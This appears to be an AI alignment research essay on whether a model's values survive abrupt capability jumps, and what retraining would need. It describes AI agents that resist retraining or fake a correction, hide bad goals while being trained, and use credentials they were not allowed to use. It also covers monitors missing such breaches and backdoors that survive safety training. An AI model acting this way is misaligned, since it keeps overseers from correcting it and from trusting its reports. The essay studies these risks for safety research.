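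The evidence from human history depends on the same choice of standard. A commenter on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* said that people from 500 years ago, put in charge of the galaxy, would have ruined it by his standards, and mentioned that they burned cats alive for entertainment. He argued that love and laughter seem like the real human values because they lasted, so we are choosing the standard after seeing which values survived. Others replied that past and present people mostly differ in their strategies for reaching shared ends such as safety and happiness. Someone who appears to be the post's author later replied that they no longer held the claim about humans quite as strongly.

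Translating old values into a new world model requires deciding what those values meant. Someone translating our ancestors' values, for example, would have to decide whether opposition to cruelty was always part of them or came later. An AI that translates its own values will make many such decisions, and a desire to preserve its values doesn't give it a reason to make them as its developers would.

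The goal of being helpful could avoid much of this difficulty. A reply to the first commenter suggests that a model sufficiently committed to this goal would ask people how to extend its goals when its ontology shifts, then translate them according to the answers. This seems the best hope for self-translation, because the model would only need to recognize that a question had come up and whom to ask, not guess the right answer. But a model whose idea of helpfulness had already split wrongly might not notice the question, or might ask it and interpret the answer in the wrong terms.

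The post lists three open problems: specifying a safe goal, putting it into a system before the turn, and making it survive translation. It doesn't claim that present training produces a goal worth preserving. A footnote adds that ordinary training for good behaviour would align what the AI does in familiar situations but not its goal. So the argument contradicts the fourth premise only if developers have already solved most of the alignment problem.

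An agent that has adopted a wrong translation of its values into its new world model has as much reason to protect that translation as it would have to protect a right one. Retraining threatens the translation, so the agent may resist its developers' attempts at repair or pretend that they have worked.

### Pope's case for retraining

Developers don't need the system's cooperation if their alignment techniques still work on it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that these techniques already carry over when human researchers find new ways to make models more capable. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven capability advances, and expects none of the 88 possible pairs to interfere catastrophically.

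His techniques include:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the usual form of preference training
- constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its own answers and then trains on them
- supervising a model's reasoning steps as well as its results
- having models write tests of other models' behaviour

The advances include better rules for dividing computing power between model size and data, improvements to the training algorithm, more compact number formats, and RETRO, a design that lets a model look things up in a large collection of text.

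Pope expects some friction. Switching to RETRO might change which settings work best for RLHF, and it would give researchers another component to analyse. He thinks "ordinary" engineering could fix such problems without abandoning RLHF. He also points out that the researchers who made these advances weren't trying to stay compatible with alignment techniques, so a deliberate effort should reduce the friction further.

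These are predictions, and Pope says somebody should test them. He suggests choosing one item from each list at random, applying the capability advance, and checking whether the alignment technique becomes less effective. That would be a good experiment, but the pairs on his lists may be too easy a test of the fourth premise. Most of the advances make training cheaper or more stable, and there is little reason to think a compact number format changes a model's idea of harm. Developers also normally train each new model's values from the start, which is easier than repairing values in a model whose concepts changed after its value training.

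His lists also date from 2023. A later commenter asked whether the argument should change now that models are trained to reason at length on hard problems. This reasoning adds a long inner process to the outer process of training, somewhat as learning within an animal's lifetime adds one to evolution. Another commenter replied that training can still adjust a model based on what it writes in its reasoning, whereas evolution has no access to what an animal experiences. But he expected developers to move towards reasoning that people can't read, which would weaken this advantage.

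Pope is less confident about AIs that keep refining their own training data. He thinks models get their values much more from data than from architecture, and that feedback loops in the data could shift an AI's values away from ones humans could accept. He still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. But he says the long-term effects of training models on other models' outputs may be harder to predict.

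### The case that techniques fail at the transition

The second claim in Krakovna and colleagues' breakdown is that techniques that worked before the transition fail during it. Soares thinks this is predictable. In a follow-up essay on other researchers' plans, he responds to the argument that each training update can make a system both more capable and better aligned, so that with the right objective, developers could train until it was capable and aligned. He replies that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training, whereas he expects many to come from elsewhere, as many human gains came from culture.

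In the lag model, an update that improves capabilities and values together adds some mismatch and removes some, while a capability gain from any other source only adds mismatch. If an AI becomes more capable by accumulating its own notes and methods, developers can still train its weights, but the concepts that changed may be in the notes. Developers could delete the notes, but they would also lose the capability gain, which they might be reluctant to give up.

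Soares also discusses plans to train a second network to report what an AI knows, including whether the AI is considering deception. He expects the AI's concepts to become unreadable to the second network just when the AI's capabilities take off. He compares this to a scientist who learns to decode what mammals see by scanning their brains throughout their evolution, but cannot interpret the scans when one species begins to think about topology. If the second network keeps up, it must have become very capable itself, and someone has to ensure that it still reports honestly.

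Pope partly agrees on this point. The main exception to his optimism is techniques that depend on a model's internal structure, because different architectures need different tools. Pope is thinking of changes in architecture and Soares of changes in concepts, but both expect inspection tools to be less durable than training methods. That would make repair harder, because behavioural tests often can't show that a concept has split, and developers would need inspection tools to find out.

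Krakovna and colleagues respond to the second claim by proposing that developers do most of the work before the turn. Developers would watch a model during training for signs that it has goals and signs that it knows it is being trained. If the model had good goals but didn't know it was being trained, they would teach it that. They would start again if they found bad goals or early signs of deception, or if a jump was approaching and the model's goals weren't right. Good goals need to come first because a model that understands its situation while it has bad goals has reason to hide them.

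This plan has problems. Models that only pretend to be aligned may greatly outnumber aligned ones. Developers may know that a jump is likely without knowing exactly when it will happen or whether the model is aligned, so starting again whenever a jump seems likely could mean discarding good models. Tools for looking inside networks work best on simple facts and have trouble with complex goals. The search may also cost more than a company in a race would accept. Still, Krakovna and colleagues think it more promising than trying to align a possibly misaligned model during the turn. Their plan gives little support to critics of the fourth premise, because it mostly tries to make repair unnecessary.

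The dispute is partly about how much AIs change between rounds of correction. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* expects developers to learn from each generation of models and add whatever is missing to the training data or the written specification. He makes an exception for AIs that improve themselves without a human involved, which he says could invalidate the argument and which he wishes were banned. Byrnes replied, uncharitably by his own account, that the commenter was assuming a sharp left turn would never happen because none had happened so far. That isn't quite fair, since the commenter gave reasons to expect gradual progress and said when they would fail, but his optimism does depend on there being no such turn.

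### What retraining needs

Retraining can work after a jump if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices the mismatch.
2. The training signal reaches the new concepts.
3. The system is really corrected and doesn't merely appear to be.
4. There is enough time to finish before the mismatch does serious harm.

A small distortion in an AI's values is harder to notice than a large one because the AI would still behave well in nearly every familiar case. If a jump scrambled its values completely, its behaviour would probably be strange enough to attract attention, unless the AI understood that it should hide the change. Suppose an assistant that protects private information stops treating anything it can infer from purchases as private, and one conversation in 10,000 involves such an inference. A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

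A test aimed at inferences would find the problem at once, but only if its designers knew about the distinction. Existing evaluations mostly aren't built to look for new distinctions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compares techniques on alignment detection, alignment quality, computational efficiency and robustness, but doesn't separately measure whether a model's concepts have changed since its value training. Present evaluations can therefore check the first condition only for mismatches that someone has already imagined.

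The second condition is the easiest to check once developers know which cases to look at. They can collect judgements on some of the new cases, train the model on them, and see whether its answers improve on cases they held back. In the privacy example, they might train on inferences from purchases and test on inferences from travel records. If only the purchase cases improved, the training would have taught a narrow exception without extending the model's values to the new concept. Developers should also run the test with the agent's notes and tools in place, since retrained weights may behave differently when the agent reads its old notes. Pope has proposed applying a capability advance to a model that has finished its value training, then measuring how much more value training it needs. That experiment could easily include this test.

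Good results on held-back cases don't establish the third condition. A model that wants to protect its values could recognize the new cases as tests and answer them as its developers wish. Retraining can also fail without intent to deceive, as in Canale's experiments, where a planted bad behaviour survived safety training that didn't include its trigger. Tests of behaviour can expose a false correction if they include the right trigger or if the model can't tell that it is being tested, but passing them can't rule one out. Developers would need to look inside the model, and they may be unable to tell what it has learned. Krakovna and colleagues list this among the ways people could fail to help the model.

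Developers can measure part of the fourth condition. They know roughly how long it takes to collect judgements, train a model and test it again, and a measure of computational efficiency like the one in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* would help them estimate how much computation a repair would need. If each of the six updates in the lag model's sudden case took a week, the system would be above the danger threshold for about six weeks. If it stays in use during that time, developers also need to know how soon it could do serious damage and whether its concepts are still changing, and they can't learn either by testing the repaired model. They can control the time available more easily than they can measure it, by withdrawing the system until the repair is finished, but only if they have noticed that something is wrong.

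## Which training methods would make such a jump likely

A repair that takes six weeks does little good if the system's concepts change again every week. The training method largely determines how fast those concepts change and how much value training the system gets in the meantime. So the choice of method could make several of the reply's premises all true or all false.

We can assess each method by asking whether the system's concepts can change abruptly, whether value training runs at the same time, and whether anyone could notice and correct a mismatch. The remaining premise, that values don't carry over correctly by themselves, depends less on the method, because when a concept splits, the old training examples fit several values equally well, whatever caused the split.

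### Larger pretraining runs

A bigger model pretrained from scratch may represent the world quite differently from its predecessor. But its developers train its values afterwards, when its world model has mostly stopped changing, and they can take their time because the public isn't using the model yet.

Developers also get some warning. In a passage Pope quotes, OpenAI reports predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Berti and colleagues list other forecasting methods, including monitors that detect grokking during pretraining. These methods forecast scores, so a developer can use them to decide when to look for a split concept, but not to identify which concept has split.

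Pretraining is fairly safe because value training comes after it, but a developer can lose that advantage by changing the order. If a company resumes pretraining a finished chatbot on two years of new scientific papers, the model's concepts change after its value training, and nothing adjusts its values to match. The company would need to treat the result as a new model, even though it has the same name and the earlier version passed its safety tests last year.

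### Reinforcement learning that checks only answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often uses GRPO, which scores each of a model's answers to a problem against the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from them. The formula doesn't include honesty, permission or harm.

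Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them use old ones more reliably. Whether it could change a model's concepts depends on which view is right.

The best-known claim of a sudden change is in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the model R1-Zero from a pretrained network. It gave the model no worked examples and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model began to interrupt its reasoning with "wait" and go back over its work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

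DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found that their total rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. But the model hardly used "wait" at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it in bursts after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and it reports that accuracy and length both jumped as a result. A longer answer leaves more room for rechecking, so the new limit may explain part of the increase in "wait".

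Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, doubted that reinforcement learning had created the behaviour. They gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the network R1-Zero started from, and some of its answers already contained "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also found a flaw in GRPO that could explain some of the growth in length. The algorithm favours long answers when the model is wrong because it divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a 10,000-token mistake gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one.

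Later work mostly supports the doubters. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, at every stage of training, models rarely change direction partway through their reasoning and are generally less accurate when they do. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) looks for the origin of "wait" in a base model's pretraining and midtraining, and treats one well-known report of the word emerging during reinforcement learning as an isolated case. It also cites a contrary report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a trillion-parameter model. Even so, the aha moment is poor evidence of new concepts, because a model can start checking its work more often without changing how it represents anything.

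### Old abilities or new ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise *pass@k* when *k* is small and lower it when *k* is large.

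| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks much better on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

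A model with that many attempts could reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On one set of school mathematics questions, the base model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The base model was also already reasonably likely to produce the trained model's solutions. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, extended the range of problems it could solve. Distillation may therefore be more likely than reinforcement learning to bring new concepts, and because a student can also pick up its teacher's values, new concepts and new values may arrive together.

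In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base succeeded on 10.00% of single attempts, and a version they had trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 19.32%. They then had the base model write the answers, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This scored 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

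The base network, which had no reinforcement learning, wrote 96% of the tokens in the combined answers and usually continued from the borrowed tokens as well as the trained model would have. It presumably already had most of the concepts it needed. Even a few borrowed tokens can have a large effect, since each one changes what the model writes next, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. The trained model might have needed a new concept to choose those tokens, and this experiment can't rule that out.

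*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for new abilities. The researchers turned Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining, and wrote new puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept every tape that contained a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

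Ordinary GRPO training failed because every answer in a group was wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, or roughly 345,000 programs at 768 per step, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were complete solutions. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

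The algorithm probably contributes to this shape. A group of 16 attempts is useful only if at least one succeeds. About 2% of groups contain a success when 0.1% of attempts succeed, 15% when 1% succeed, and 81% when 10% succeed. The training signal therefore grows as the skill improves, and a strategy that the model finds by luck can become its usual approach within a short stretch of training.

This is closer to the reply's scenario than grokking in a network trained from scratch, because an instruction-tuned model has already been through post-training when the jump comes. But Sun and colleagues didn't measure the model's values before and after the jump or look for changes in its concepts. Their other results suggest that it learned procedures. When they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.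 It could then solve 60–70% of problems that required an unfamiliar combination of skills it had learned separately. But it stayed near zero on the problems where a new concept would have helped most, which required a different kind of insight, such as seeing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat.

The same warm-up didn't produce a jump on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model stayed at zero throughout training. Practice on other puzzles could replace the warm-up when those puzzles involved matching patterns of colours, but not when they treated the colours as binary digits, although both kinds were about equally hard.

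Two other papers also report that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies Yue and colleagues' test and argues that training on a suitable sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems it previously could not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at small sub-tasks it can already do, which lets it build long solutions that the base model never produced.

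That second argument may reconcile much of the evidence. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-token answers scored by exact match. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time will almost certainly fail in all of 128 attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds in about a third of attempts. The ability is new in practice, even though the model could already do every step. Such a jump would satisfy the reply's first premise but wouldn't support its second.

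### Values during answer-checking

DeepSeek's finished model, R1, had more value training than R1-Zero, but only during parts of its training. After earlier rounds of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, R1 went through a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this stage included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 steps. For the first 1,300, the fraction *k* in the lag model was probably close to zero.

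DeepSeek used preference reward only in the final 400 steps because, with more, the model tended to exploit the reward model's flaws. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. A developer using a reward model like this one therefore can't run value training all the time without doing damage. The final 400 steps might still be enough to refit the values if the training examples include the cases where a concept has split.

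Training on checkable answers can also remove a constraint that limits how far a model's values change. Preference training usually penalizes a model for moving far from an earlier version of itself, because the reward model is accurate only near that version. A program that checks sums is accurate however much the model changes, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. That makes sense for mathematics, but without the penalty the model can also lose dispositions that the training doesn't reward.

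Developers may not be able to catch a problem by reading the model's written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers isn't enough to make the reasoning checkable, or to make the answer depend on it. One of its tests is whether a second model can tell from the reasoning alone which answer it supports. R1-Zero's reasoning also sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance, so developers may have to accept weaker performance to get legible reasoning.

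### Training agents on long tasks

Yue and colleagues suggest that models might gain new abilities if they trained by acting in an environment over many turns. An agent that spends hours or days on one task runs programs, reads the results, writes files and changes its plan. It faces situations that depend on its own earlier actions, so it has more chances to form new concepts than a model that answers one mathematics problem at a time. Some of these concepts would last only as long as the context or notes that hold them, but training on successful runs could make them permanent.

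Rewards are harder to get right on such tasks. A program can check that the agent's software works, but it may not be able to check whether the agent had permission for everything it did. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, so if an agent uses a password it shouldn't have and then finishes the task, the update makes using the password more likely, along with all the useful steps. Developers can penalize the agent for this only if they detect it.

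An agent's overseers have a complete log to search, and they can stop a task halfway. But if one of the 2,000 actions in a run is a breach, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 5% chance of seeing it. An automated monitor can read them all, but it applies the categories its designers gave it. If the agent has learned to distinguish the systems it is allowed to use from those it is able to open, and the monitor hasn't, the monitor may miss cases where the agent opens a system without permission.

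### Open-ended learning

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* describes a kind of learning that would put much more strain on a system's concepts. Byrnes gives the example of human mathematicians. If a group of them is locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, they will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. This requires a way to generate ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way for new ideas to keep building on those selected earlier, without any fixed end. Natural selection has the same three parts, with genetic variations in place of ideas.

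Byrnes thinks Pope's account of human progress covers only how people pass on ideas. Pope expects no sudden change because language models, like people, pass on ideas at a high rate. But Byrnes argues that nonsense accumulates when nobody selects among the ideas, and gives the example of misleading AI-generated pictures that flood search results. He expects a much bigger change when AI systems can also tell which ideas make sense and keep building on those.

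Selection can rely on outside evidence. The chess program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself because a simulator determined who had won, and proof-checking software can provide similar feedback in formal mathematics. Law, military strategy and running a business have no comparable check. People manage in these fields by using what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what they know. Discernment improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers. In Byrnes's view, discernment drives and directs learning, with outside evidence as its input.

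In early 2025, Byrnes accepted that language models had some discernment, since they could notice halfway through an answer that an idea didn't work. But a person who notices a wrong belief can drop it for good, and a scientific field can remove an error from its textbooks so that the next generation doesn't learn it. A language model of the time could build on its corrections only within one context or when people trained it again, and that training stayed partly tied to what humans already knew.

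A system with all three parts would repeatedly change its own situation. Suppose an AI that runs a business has learned to be honest with its customers. It first comes to distinguish the people who pay from the people who use the product. Later it sells mostly to other companies' software agents, and then it invents a contract under which buyers and sellers swap roles from hour to hour. Each change builds on the last, and human judgements about the first wouldn't settle whom the AI owes honesty under the contract. This is why Byrnes expects repeated ontological crises. He compares them to shifts in a person's goals over decades, and thinks we learn little about them by watching a model answer one question.

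He considers the possibility that a developer starts a training run with a better algorithm and the system keeps improving, though he thinks a transition more gradual than a single run is likelier. Even if the method arrives gradually, a particular system could change quickly once it has it. A two-year transition could end with a system that revises its concepts every day. Small revisions would still add up to a large mismatch between its concepts and its values unless someone refitted the values at the same rate.

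People could do that by staying involved in every round and giving their opinion of each new option the system found. Byrnes believes many optimists imagine this arrangement because it is how people use language models now. He doubts it will last, because he thinks people are involved today because models can't select and accumulate without them. He makes a similar objection to plans for AI to take over most alignment research, arguing that an AI that could multiply researchers' output tenfold would already need open-ended learning, so it would arrive too late to help prepare for the transition.

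Existing methods have parts of what he describes. In Sun and colleagues' coding experiment, the model generated programs, tests selected among them, and the results accumulated in the weights. But the learning was open-ended only within limits set by people, who supplied the puzzles, the tests and the two-stage reward. Without partial credit, the process never got started.

A memory that persists between tasks lets an agent keep a correction without further training. If the agent only adds notes, the memory is something like a longer context. The agent would fit Byrnes's description well if it also tested its notes, deleted the wrong ones and did better in its hundredth week than in its tenth on problems with no answer key. Continual learning, in which a system updates its weights as it works, could take this further, since what the system learned wouldn't have to fit in a context. It would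 also be harder to supervise, because people can read and delete notes but can't read a change in the weights the same way.

### AI systems that do AI research

People often conflate AI research by AI systems with open-ended learning. Byrnes explains the difference with human history. Automated AI research resembles early humans breeding cleverer descendants, which they didn't do. Open-ended learning resembles how humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains.

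In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes two ways AI progress could still accelerate sharply. AI systems might contribute to research on their own capabilities, and he expects progress to speed up abruptly around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or they might seek out training data that gives them useful abilities. For example, an AI could improve at bioengineering by running and analysing experiments much faster than human scientists do.

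He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human turn, because neither would suddenly introduce, as culture did, a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before. Researchers can also experiment on both in advance, since some AI systems already explore and learn as they go. He sees no reason for abilities to improve in every field at once unless the training data expand to cover those fields.

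Pope worries more about the data route, because its feedback loops could change a model's values as well as its abilities. In the reply's terms, the same process would change both the model's concepts and its values, and nothing would guarantee that they still matched.

Pope also thinks the need for fresh data limits this route, because an AI will struggle to extend its skills to a new field without gathering data from it. If so, developers could get some warning of where an AI's concepts might change by watching what data it collects. Byrnes strongly disagrees that the need for fresh data is such a limit. Some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and he says that in his own field, neuroscience, the evidence often sits unused in published papers. If he is right, counting an AI's experiments would be a poor way to tell how much its understanding had changed.

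Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans were still supervising the work in August, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the size of the rise is less certain than its direction. Cunningham and colleagues, also in September 2026, find that the feedback loops in which better AI speeds up AI research are not yet self-sustaining. If a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains level off at a total of about 20%. If each improvement instead brings a larger one, the gains continue until something else limits them.

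Faster research mainly reduces the time available to refit a model's values. It doesn't by itself make any model's concepts change more abruptly, because a company could use AI researchers to design its next model and still pretrain it in the ordinary way and train its values afterwards. Suppose that refitting takes six weeks and the company produces a new generation every 24 weeks. If capability research goes four times as fast, a new generation arrives every six weeks and refitting takes up the whole interval. At eight times the speed, the interval is three weeks, and the company must either hold back a finished model or release one whose values it has only half refitted.

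AI systems that do research could also speed up refitting, for instance by searching for split concepts and writing test cases. They can't fully replace the people who judge what a value was supposed to mean, so that work may become the bottleneck. They might also find a way to make models capable of open-ended learning. That would change the training method as well as the schedule, and could shorten the transition, which Byrnes expects to take a couple of years.

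Open-ended learning is the training method most likely to make all four premises true at once. The most similar method that researchers have studied closely is training on checkable answers. The second premise is the weakest for that method, because the clearest jumps seem to be new procedures that use concepts the model already had.

| Method | Can concepts change abruptly? | Does value training run at the same time? | Could anyone notice and correct the result? |
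|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Yes, from one model to the next | No, but developers train the new model's values afterwards | Yes, before release, if the tests cover the new distinctions |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Skills can jump, but nobody has shown this for the concepts behind values | Little or none for long stretches | Often before release, though written reasoning is an unreliable guide |
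| Training agents on long tasks | Plausibly, both within a task and through training | Only for breaches that developers detect | In part, since logs are complete but very long |
| Open-ended learning | Yes, and repeatedly | Only if people keep supplying judgements as the system learns | With difficulty, because the system reaches ideas that no test included |
| AI-run AI research | Only as much as the method it produces allows | As in the method it produces | Yes in principle, but with less time |
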